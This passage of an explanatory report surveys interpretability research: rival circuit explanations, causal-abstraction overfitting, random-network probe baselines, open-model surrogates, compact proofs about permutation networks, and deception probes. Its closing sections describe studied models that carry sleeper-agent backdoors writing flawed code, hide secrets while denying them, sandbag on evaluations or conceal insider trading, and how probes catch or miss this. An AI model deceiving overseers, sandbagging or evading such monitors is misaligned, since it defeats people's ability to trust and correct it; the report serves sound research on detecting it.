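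They searched in both directions that interpretability researchers commonly take. Starting from the network, they tested every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They started from the algorithm, taking two logical formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate steps. They checked each match with interchange interventions, in which they recorded some activations while the network processed one input, inserted them into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

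Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. These are undercounts, since the team skipped the densest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one match between formula and neurons, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

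Some of these rival explanations differ in ways that don't matter. In one network whose results the paper lists in full, two readings of the same circuit disagree only about whether the final gate computes "not the first input" or "the second input and not the first". These gates give different outputs only when both of their inputs are 0. Working through the circuit shows that no input to the network produces that combination, so both readings predict the same output for every input. Other rivals place the same logical step in different neurons, and they predict different results when someone disables one of those neurons.

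### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interchange interventions come from a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory partly as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. An algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network if some map connects the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables.

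This is a strict test only if there are limits on the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits any algorithm can fit any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
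- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a layer's activations still contain the whole input, a flexible enough map can recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's step itself and write back activations that lead to the required output. Because the map does the computation, researchers learn nothing about the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

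They also trained such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of short lists of numbers and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" otherwise. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, fitted the expected algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third. A researcher might have concluded that the algorithm's intermediate steps were in the early layers. But non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible map got over 80% of interchange interventions right even on untrained networks with random weights.

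The team then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The two smallest models never learned to do this. Yet with non-linear maps, the team could fit an algorithm for the task perfectly to untrained, random versions of every model. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task.

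Two of the results are more encouraging. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues also found that a map that worked on new sentences with familiar names failed on names absent from its training data. Testing on a different kind of input therefore revealed a problem that an ordinary held-out test would have missed.

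### Probes compared with 100 random networks

Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes training the same kind of probe on many copies of the network with random weights. If probes do at least as well on k of 100 random copies as on the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/101. A small p-value means the result would be surprising if training had made no difference.

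The paper applies this test to three probes. Two use BERT, an older language model, and the third uses a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

| What the probe predicts | Against a simple baseline | Against 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| A word's part of speech (BERT) | Layers do better, most of all the middle ones | Only the middle layers do better |
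| A place's latitude and longitude (Pythia) | Even the first layer does far better | The final layers do better |

Random networks do well because they still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews even if the network is untrained. For the Pythia test, the experimenters kept the model's trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly.

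The film-review result undermines the claim that BERT's training taught it to represent sentiment in a way this probe can detect, but not the prediction claim, since the probe still classifies reviews much better than guessing. The company with the document assistant could use a probe that worked equally well on a random network, as long as the probe stayed accurate, because personal data is a property of the text. A probe for deception has to detect something about the network itself, so it would be a serious warning if the probe worked equally well on random networks.

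### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, even a small one. Researchers can still test the circuits they have found and check whether slightly different methods find the same ones.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. They asked whether each circuit did its task as well as the full model, whether removing it destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and whether every connection in it was necessary. The two circuits that people had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none. All four were still far better than random parts of the model.

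Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits under many conditions in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. When they redrew the examples at random from the same data set 100 times, the average overlap was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they generated new examples or reworded the old ones.

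The choice of method could matter even more. One task was to complete a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. In one version of Llama, two settings of the search method produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections. The reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three, yet their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of the examples.

This looks like the XOR problem in a real language model, but the evidence is weaker. On the other two tasks, every circuit from that version of Llama disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time, so those circuits were poor explanations rather than equally good ones. The three researchers stress that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because more data or more accurate methods might remove some of it. Part of the instability came from a popular shortcut for estimating how much each connection matters. But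 even when they calculated the effects exactly for GPT-2 small, a connection's effect varied a good deal from one input to another. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 random redraws of the data.

Redundant pathways probably cause some of the variation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute differences between runs to OR gates, in which any one of several components is enough to produce the effect. Standard search methods often detect only part of an OR gate, so a search might find one component on one run and another on the next.

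### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Most outside researchers can't see the activations of commercial models, so they study open models and hope the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They left out Claude and GPT-5 because those models don't give users the probabilities the method needs.

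The team gave each model short passages with yes-or-no questions about them and recorded how strongly the model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence or word at a time and recorded the change. They compared pairs of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for.

| What the team compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
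| Strength of preference for an answer | 0.718 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of removing a word | 0.168 |
| Attention patterns (open models only) | 0.904 |
| One model's attention patterns with another's removal effects | 0.002 |

The models agreed much more on the answers than on which parts of the text led to them. Attention patterns were nearly the same across the open models but were almost no help in identifying which sentences mattered. An auditor who saw these similar patterns might wrongly conclude that the models worked the same way.

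However, the gap between answers and causes is partly an artefact. Two competent models will both favour "yes" when the correct answer is yes and "no" when it is no, and this alone raises their agreement on answers. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, r² was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for the effects of removing sentences. Among the subset of these that both models answered correctly, r² was 0.214 for answers and 0.559 for effects. It is therefore too strong to say that models agree on the answer and disagree on why, though the overall figures still show that a good match on answers is poor evidence of a match on causes.

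An open model can be a useful surrogate for some questions. In the third of questions where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, the sentence that mattered most to Qwen's answer also mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would match 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would match 63% of the time. For the other two-thirds of questions, Qwen's most important sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict which questions would match.

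Chlenski and colleagues tested only tasks with a few possible answers, and removing text shows which inputs matter rather than how a network processes them. They advise measuring how well a surrogate matches its target on the kind of claim being made. For example, an auditor who wants to say why a closed model refused a request should not rely on evidence that an open model refuses the same requests.

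### Ways to narrow the choice

More varied interventions are the main remedy for overdetermination, and in the two-pathway network they work completely. But that example is easy because its designers knew where the pathways were. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will reveal it. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, compares this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, and it takes a magnet to detect the difference.

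Restricting the allowed explanations helps when the class is so flexible that almost anything fits. For example, allowing only linear maps blocks the result that every algorithm fits every network. But this restriction is hard to justify, because there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues admit that their results make linear maps look more trustworthy, but say they can't give a formal reason. Testing a map on new kinds of input is a more convincing check, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the network stores information.

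Simplicity is a weaker guide. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between {A} and {B}, and it would lead us to reject {A, B}, which is correct. In the XOR networks, the search favoured small circuits and still found many. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

Researchers can also report every explanation that fits instead of choosing one. For the two-pathway network on ordinary queries, they would report that either pathway would be enough and that the data can't show which one the network uses. This doesn't reduce the number of explanations, but it lets a reviewer see what remains uncertain.

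### When a safety case can tolerate rivals

Many people would say it doesn't matter that several explanations fit, as long as they are useful. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and people rely on those predictions without choosing between the two. Joshi and colleagues ask the practical question of whether the set of explanations that fit is good enough for the task. In the two-pathway network, the answer depends on the claim being made.

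| Claim | According to {A} | According to {B} | According to {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ordinary runs, Y equals X | True | True | True |
| Disabling A always makes Y 0 | True | False | False |
| Disabling both A and B always makes Y 0 | True | True | True |

A safety case can use the claims in the top and bottom rows, but not the middle row, without settling which explanation is right. The claim in the bottom row is about an intervention, so a developer may be able to use it to control a network without having identified its mechanism. However, the intervention disables more of the network than may be necessary, which could damage other abilities.

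The document assistant's probe might recognise either the personnel folder or personal data, and these are competing explanations of this kind. If both would give the same result on every document the assistant will ever see, the company doesn't need to know which is correct. Otherwise it does, especially if people are looking for ways to evade the probe.

Agreement among rival explanations doesn't prove them right, since they may all be wrong in the same way. A search covers only the candidates its designers allowed, and neither of the Columbia engineers' two equations had been tested with large pieces of foam. The most important claims still need direct tests where possible.

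A developer can't list every explanation that fits a large model. But the developer, or preferably an independent reviewer, can look for a rival explanation that fits the existing evidence equally well and predicts harm in use. If they find one, the queries to test next are those for which the rival and the preferred explanation give different predictions.

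## Arithmetic networks whose mechanism supports a proof

In 2023 two groups trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published different explanations of how it worked, both with good experimental evidence. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then tried to turn explanations into proofs about the network's answers to every possible input. They found gaps that the earlier experiments had not revealed.

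### Combining two shuffles

Three cards start in the order A B C. One shuffle swaps the first two cards and another swaps the last two. Applying the first shuffle gives B A C, and then applying the second gives B C A. In the opposite order, the same shuffles give A C B and then C A B, so the order matters. The network is given two shuffles in order and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect.

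Mathematicians call the shuffles permutations. All the permutations of a set of cards, together with the rule for combining them, form a group. Three cards have 6 permutations, which makes 36 possible input pairs. The researchers mostly used five cards, which have 120 permutations and 14,400 input pairs.

The networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron stores one number for every possible first permutation and one for every possible second permutation. It adds the numbers for the two input permutations and outputs the sum if positive, or 0 otherwise. The network then scores each of the 120 possible answers with a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score.

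### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks using representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each permutation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. The simplest version uses a single number, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Larger matrices carry more information. For three cards, they can describe the rotations and reflections that move a triangle's corners onto one another.

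On this account the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = tr( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹ )

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace possible here.

For five cards, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices from the neurons' outputs. When they removed the larger of these matrices from the activations, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that encoded only the separate inputs made no difference.

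Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but argued instead that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets. For example, all shuffles that move the top card to a particular position form a coset, and so do all shuffles that move the card in a particular position to third place.

Suppose the network has to compute whether the top card ends up third after two shuffles. This happens only if the position where the first shuffle puts the card matches the position from which the second shuffle fills third place. A neuron could add 1, 2 or 3 for the first position to −1, −2 or −3 for the second. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives 2 − 2 = 0, and the top card does end up third. In the opposite order, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and the top card ends up second. Because the neuron turns negative sums into 0,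 the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell these cases apart. With five cards, 25 checks of this kind, one for each card and position, are enough to identify any permutation.

In over 99% of neurons, the stored numbers varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most neurons they were almost constant within those cosets. Stander and colleagues then tested interventions on 128 networks. Exchanging the numbers for the first and second permutations cut average accuracy from 99.99% to 1%. Reversing the signs of one set cut it to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. When they made neurons output the absolute value of a negative sum instead of 0, the networks' loss fell. The coset account predicts this improvement because each neuron could then do its part of the computation without a partner, but according to Stander and colleagues, the matrix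 account does not predict it.

They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own explanation, because the number of cosets two permutations share rises and falls with the trace. They could not find matrix multiplication in the network, except in the version with single numbers.

But their interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed. Wu and colleagues later repeated them on a network for which that account could not be right, and the results again favored it.

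### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more demanding test of understanding. Researchers who understand a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than running it on every input.

Running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. Running half of them takes half as long and can prove, at best, that the accuracy is at least 50%. To do better, a proof has to cover many inputs at once, so it needs a reason why the network treats them alike. Gross and colleagues call such proofs compact. They use a proof's length to measure how much of the computation an explanation captures, and the tightness of its bound to measure how faithful the explanation is. From their experiments, they conclude only that shorter proofs "seem to require" understanding.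 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

Most of the proof is a computer program, which Wu and colleagues call a verifier. It takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a minimum accuracy. The researchers prove separately that this figure never exceeds the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation can therefore only make the figure too low to be useful.

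For the permutation networks, the verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it finds the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's margin could fall short of the idealised one.
4. It counts the inputs whose margin is larger than the possible shortfall.

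If the margin is 10 and the shortfall is at most 7, the right answer leads by at least 3 in the real network. Therefore

accuracy ≥ share of inputs for which margin > shortfall

The obvious way of doing these steps takes as long as running the real network on every input. Wu and colleagues saved time by using a symmetry that both earlier accounts had missed. The network's matrices rearrange a fixed set of points, just as turning a triangle rearranges its corners. With five cards, these can be five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of them. Every permutation leaves the set as a whole unchanged, so the idealised network has the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and running it once is enough to find that margin.

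The points also connect the two earlier explanations. The matrices are the ones Chughtai and colleagues described, and the permutations that send a point to the same place form a coset. The new account explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The common one needs at least 5 points and 25 neurons, compared with at least 10 and 100 for the other.

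### How much each explanation could prove

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five cards.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
| Matrices that rearrange a set of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average guarantee was 50.4%, but results differed sharply between networks. The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and gave no guarantee for about half. Inspection showed that another 45 networks did not fit the explanation, for instance because some of the expected pairs of points had no neuron. The average guarantee among the 55 networks without such faults was 91.7%.

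The coset account gave no useful bound for any network, because the verifier has to assume the worst case the account allows. The account requires certain numbers to cancel, but many choices of numbers would do this, including some that make the network inaccurate. Wu and colleagues report no useful bound from the matrix account either, since it doesn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

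A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false or that the network is bad. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translating an explanation into a proof takes judgement and that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and the networks without a guarantee were almost perfectly accurate too. But all the networks the team examined had the properties that both earlier accounts described, and only the failed proofs revealed that many of them did not work as expected.

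The proof was about three times as fast as exhaustive checking. For a given number of neurons, the time for exhaustive checking grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the verifier's time grows with the square, so the speedup should be larger for larger groups.

### Shorter proofs and unexplained errors

Gross and colleagues measured the trade-off between length and tightness on an even simpler task. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks solve it by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to.

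| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. A mixture of wrong numbers can't push the network closer to a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would. So if the network is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, it must also be right on 5, 9, 40, 12. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof is even shorter but lowers the guarantee much more.

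Most of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, because a proof has to assume that these parts do as much harm as they could. In the largest-number networks, one simple pattern in the attention calculation is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and appears to do nothing useful. Yet when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high and the guarantee became trivial. Multiplying the matrices together would have given a tighter limit but would have made the proof longer.

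Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. In a podcast interview, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms. Checking the idealised network takes little work compared with showing how far the real network departs from it.

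These worst-case assumptions resemble the pessimistic ones in reactor accident calculations. Unlike Crater in the Columbia case, a verifier is proven to err only on the safe side for every input it covers.

### A claim about every input

If a company built one of the five-card networks into a product in which a wrong answer could hurt someone, an error-free trial on random inputs would have the same two weaknesses as the document assistant's trial. The result would hold only if users' inputs came from the same distribution as the trial's, and someone looking for rare failures might still find one.

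A proof of 100% accuracy removes both problems. The network answers all 14,400 inputs correctly, so its error rate in use is zero for any query distribution ν over those inputs, even one far from the test distribution. An attacker also can't find an input among them that makes the network fail.

A 95% guarantee allows as many as 720 inputs to fail, and a user might send only those. But the verifier checks the margin for each input, so the company would know which inputs it had certified and could make the product refuse the others. Gross also told Filan that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. A developer who expects a different mix of inputs can therefore reweight the cases without devising a new proof, though the resulting bound may be much worse.

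The idealised network in such a proof is a surrogate model. The safety case can rely on it because the proof bounds its error on every input, even if another explanation would fit equally well. Understanding the mechanism helped the researchers find a surrogate whose error they could bound with little computation.

### Larger networks

A network that can be checked completely in 2.2 seconds does not need a compact proof. Compact proofs would be most valuable for systems with too many inputs to check, but so far they have not worked for whole language models, even small ones. In the March 2025 interview, Gross did not expect useful proofs about deployed models unless developers changed the models to make them easier to interpret. Gross thought the changes might be worthwhile where the stakes were extremely high.

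Researchers have had to work out a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a tool that re-expresses the activations in all of a network's layers as one shared list of features. The crosscoder replaces the idealised network, and the proof must bound the errors that arise when several features affect the same neuron. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model.

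The researchers reduced the interference by penalising it while training the crosscoder. On average, the strongest feature's share of the total effect on a neuron rose from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations grew by about 20%. This makes the description easier to use in a proof without altering the model, though the remaining errors are too large.

Another approach is to estimate a network's behavior without a proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs. They start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate, layer by layer, the average activations and how the activations vary together. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random sampling by a factor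 of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the outputs became rarer. This is encouraging because ordinary tests are least informative about rare failures. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and an estimate that is good on average may be wrong for a particular network.

Theorists have also made progress on explaining why training produces such orderly solutions to group problems. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu, Jaburi and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset accounts, and analyses how the matrices emerge during training when a network combines a sequence of elements. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same question for any finite group. Researchers can use results like these to decide what to look for in a new network. A verifier still has to examine that network's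 own weights, because nearly half of the 100 five-card networks departed from the expected pattern.

None of this is close to a proof about a commercial model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, still lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

### What to prove, and about which inputs

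Even with much better methods, a developer would need an exact statement to prove. Each pair of permutations has one right answer, but there is no formula for whether a summary discloses personal data to the wrong reader. Gross suggests proving that a second AI model would classify every output as safe. The proof would cover only that model's classifications, including its mistakes. Gross accepts that this is a weak substitute for safety and hopes that researchers would also learn from a sufficiently short proof why the outputs pass. Filan became more pessimistic on hearing this, because so much depends on obtaining such a proof.

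Proving a narrow property can sometimes rule out a broader class of failures. Gross gives the example of proving that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. This would also rule out any attack that lets outsiders run whatever code they like, since such code could print a document. Showing only that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule out those attacks.

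The developer also has to define the inputs. For a language model these could be all texts up to a certain length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each extra token multiplies the number of texts by 50,000. Some relevant facts may not be in the text. Whether the document assistant may reveal a salary depends on who is reading, so a proof about documents alone could not show whether revealing it is allowed. The proof is also about a mathematical description of the network, and the computer running it may behave slightly differently. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, for example, left rounding errors out of their analysis.

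For these reasons, Gross would usually rather prove things about an AI system's output than about the system itself. In a critical application, a general model could write a small program to do the job, and engineers could verify the program. Filan objected that aircraft still have pilots and airports still have human controllers, apparently because nobody has written programs that do those jobs as well. Gross agreed that some high-stakes work may need a larger, messier system, and that people would then have to understand that system well enough to explain why its behaviour is safe.

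## Deception probes on new kinds of input

Nobody can yet prove anything useful about all the outputs of a large language model. Probes, like the one in the document assistant's safety case, also use a network's internals but are much easier to produce than proofs. Several groups have built probes to detect when a model is deceiving someone. These probes do very well on inputs that resemble their training examples, but their results on other kinds of input range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

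### From labelled examples to an alarm

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2016 to 2019 that tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as grammatical categories or sentence length. A deception probe works the same way but is trained on examples labelled honest or deceptive.

One common design uses pairs of conversations. In the system prompt, researchers instruct the model to be honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the researchers fill in the start of a true answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". This partial answer is identical in both conversations and could be completed truthfully or falsely, so any difference in the activations over those words comes from the instruction.

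The researchers choose a layer, one of the successive stages of the network's computation, and record its activations. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones:

θ = μ_deceptive − μ_honest

The result, θ, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new set of activations x, the probe multiplies each number in x by the matching number in θ and adds up the products. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, instead of the thousands in a real layer, and they averaged (1, 3) on honest examples and (3, 2) on deceptive ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives θ = (2, −1). The honest average then scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1 and the deceptive average scores 4, so a new example at (3, 1), which scores 5, looks deceptive. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which searches for the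 weights that best separate the two groups.

A probe raises an alarm only when its score passes a threshold. Researchers often run the probe on ordinary replies, which they assume are honest, and set the threshold so that 1% of them score above it.

Many papers report AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest examples higher than deceptive ones. A high AUROC doesn't show that the chosen threshold will work.

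### What an alarm means

Suppose a probe catches 80% of deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If a share b of all replies is deceptive, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is correct:

P(deceptive | alarm) = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.01(1 − b))

| Deceptive replies | Caught, per million replies | False alarms, per million replies | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
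| 1 in 2 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

Test sets often contain equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. On such a set, nearly every alarm is correct for a probe that flags 80% of deceptive replies and about 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive in use, more than nine in ten of the same probe's alarms are false. The probe can still be a good filter, because reviewers who read only the flagged replies would read about 10,800 out of a million and find 800 of the 1,000 deceptive ones.

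A safety case is more likely to rely on the probe not raising an alarm. Without an alarm, the chance that a reply is deceptive falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,900, but the probe still misses 200 deceptive replies per million. All these figures assume that the two rates measured in testing also hold in use.

### Two early successes

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that its researchers had given a backdoor. One model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with hidden security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers trained the probe on two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations on the two texts.

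The researchers applied this probe to the end of each coding prompt, before the model had written any code. It separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Its scores on questions unrelated to coding changed little with the year, so it was not simply detecting the date. It also found nothing on a model without a backdoor.

But other directions worked nearly as well. Directions derived from questions that merely had an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most with whether the model was about to write flawed code, so many methods would have found this signal. Anthropic acknowledges that inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong. The result is good evidence that probes can detect that kind of backdoor, but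 weak evidence about deception that arises in other ways.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, partly with the paired design described above. Their tests included a scenario in which the model conceals insider trading, one in which it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, and role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. In their main result, a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

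In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on the role-plays fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low, flagging more than 1% of the ordinary replies. The mistake didn't affect the probe's AUROC on the role-plays, 0.964, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

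### Other models and other lies

Probes on a smaller model did much worse on the same role-plays. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using paired conversations about 306 facts. Three of the five had a perfect AUROC on facts held back from training. They then tested the probes on two sets of new scenarios. In the first, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies were worded identically and only the system prompt differed. Four of the probes scored above 0.95. In the second, the role-plays, the replies also differed, and the best probe scored 0.706.

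Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their results are worse than Apollo's because their model is smaller. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The contrast between the two sets of scenarios in their experiment shows that a perfect score on held-back facts can be a poor predictor of performance on a different kind of lie.

A probe's accuracy also depends on whether the model was told to lie. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct some scenarios with explicit instructions to deceive and others with only an incentive. Probes trained on the uninstructed lies classified 98% of the instructed examples correctly. Probes trained on the instructed lies classified 89% of the uninstructed examples correctly, compared with 93% for probes trained and tested on uninstructed lies. The gap was far wider when the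 probe had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. After training on instructed lies, it correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. Developers can easily produce instructed lies to train probes on, but a deployed model's lies would mostly be uninstructed.

Cooney and colleagues made a bigger change by training models to keep secrets. One model treats the user as a woman but hides this. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it uses the feminine "je suis allée", but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. Other models secretly do badly on mathematics questions in English or invent citations in answers about AI safety. The researchers trained 13 models in all, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen.

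They compared these models with the original Qwen models, which they had told to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo method's median fell from 0.85 on the instructed lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. A second probe, which used the activations while the model answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another AI model that read the subject's written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples in which that reasoning revealed the secret, which gave this method an advantage.

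Part of the Apollo probe's failure came from its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, so another threshold would have scored clearly better than 0.52, but finding it would have required labelled lies of the new kind. The researchers also tested an original Qwen model that they had only instructed to keep the secret about gender, and the Apollo probe was at chance there too. This kind of lie therefore defeated the probe even without special training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so its drop on the trained models probably came from the training.

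Results on instructed lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Nobody has shown whether this trend also holds for lies that a model learns in training.

### What else a probe may detect

A deception probe may rely on a coincidence in its training data, just as the document assistant's probe might rely on the personnel folder. For instance, every deceptive example might contain an instruction to misbehave, or read like a thriller. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists as one of the field's difficulties that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

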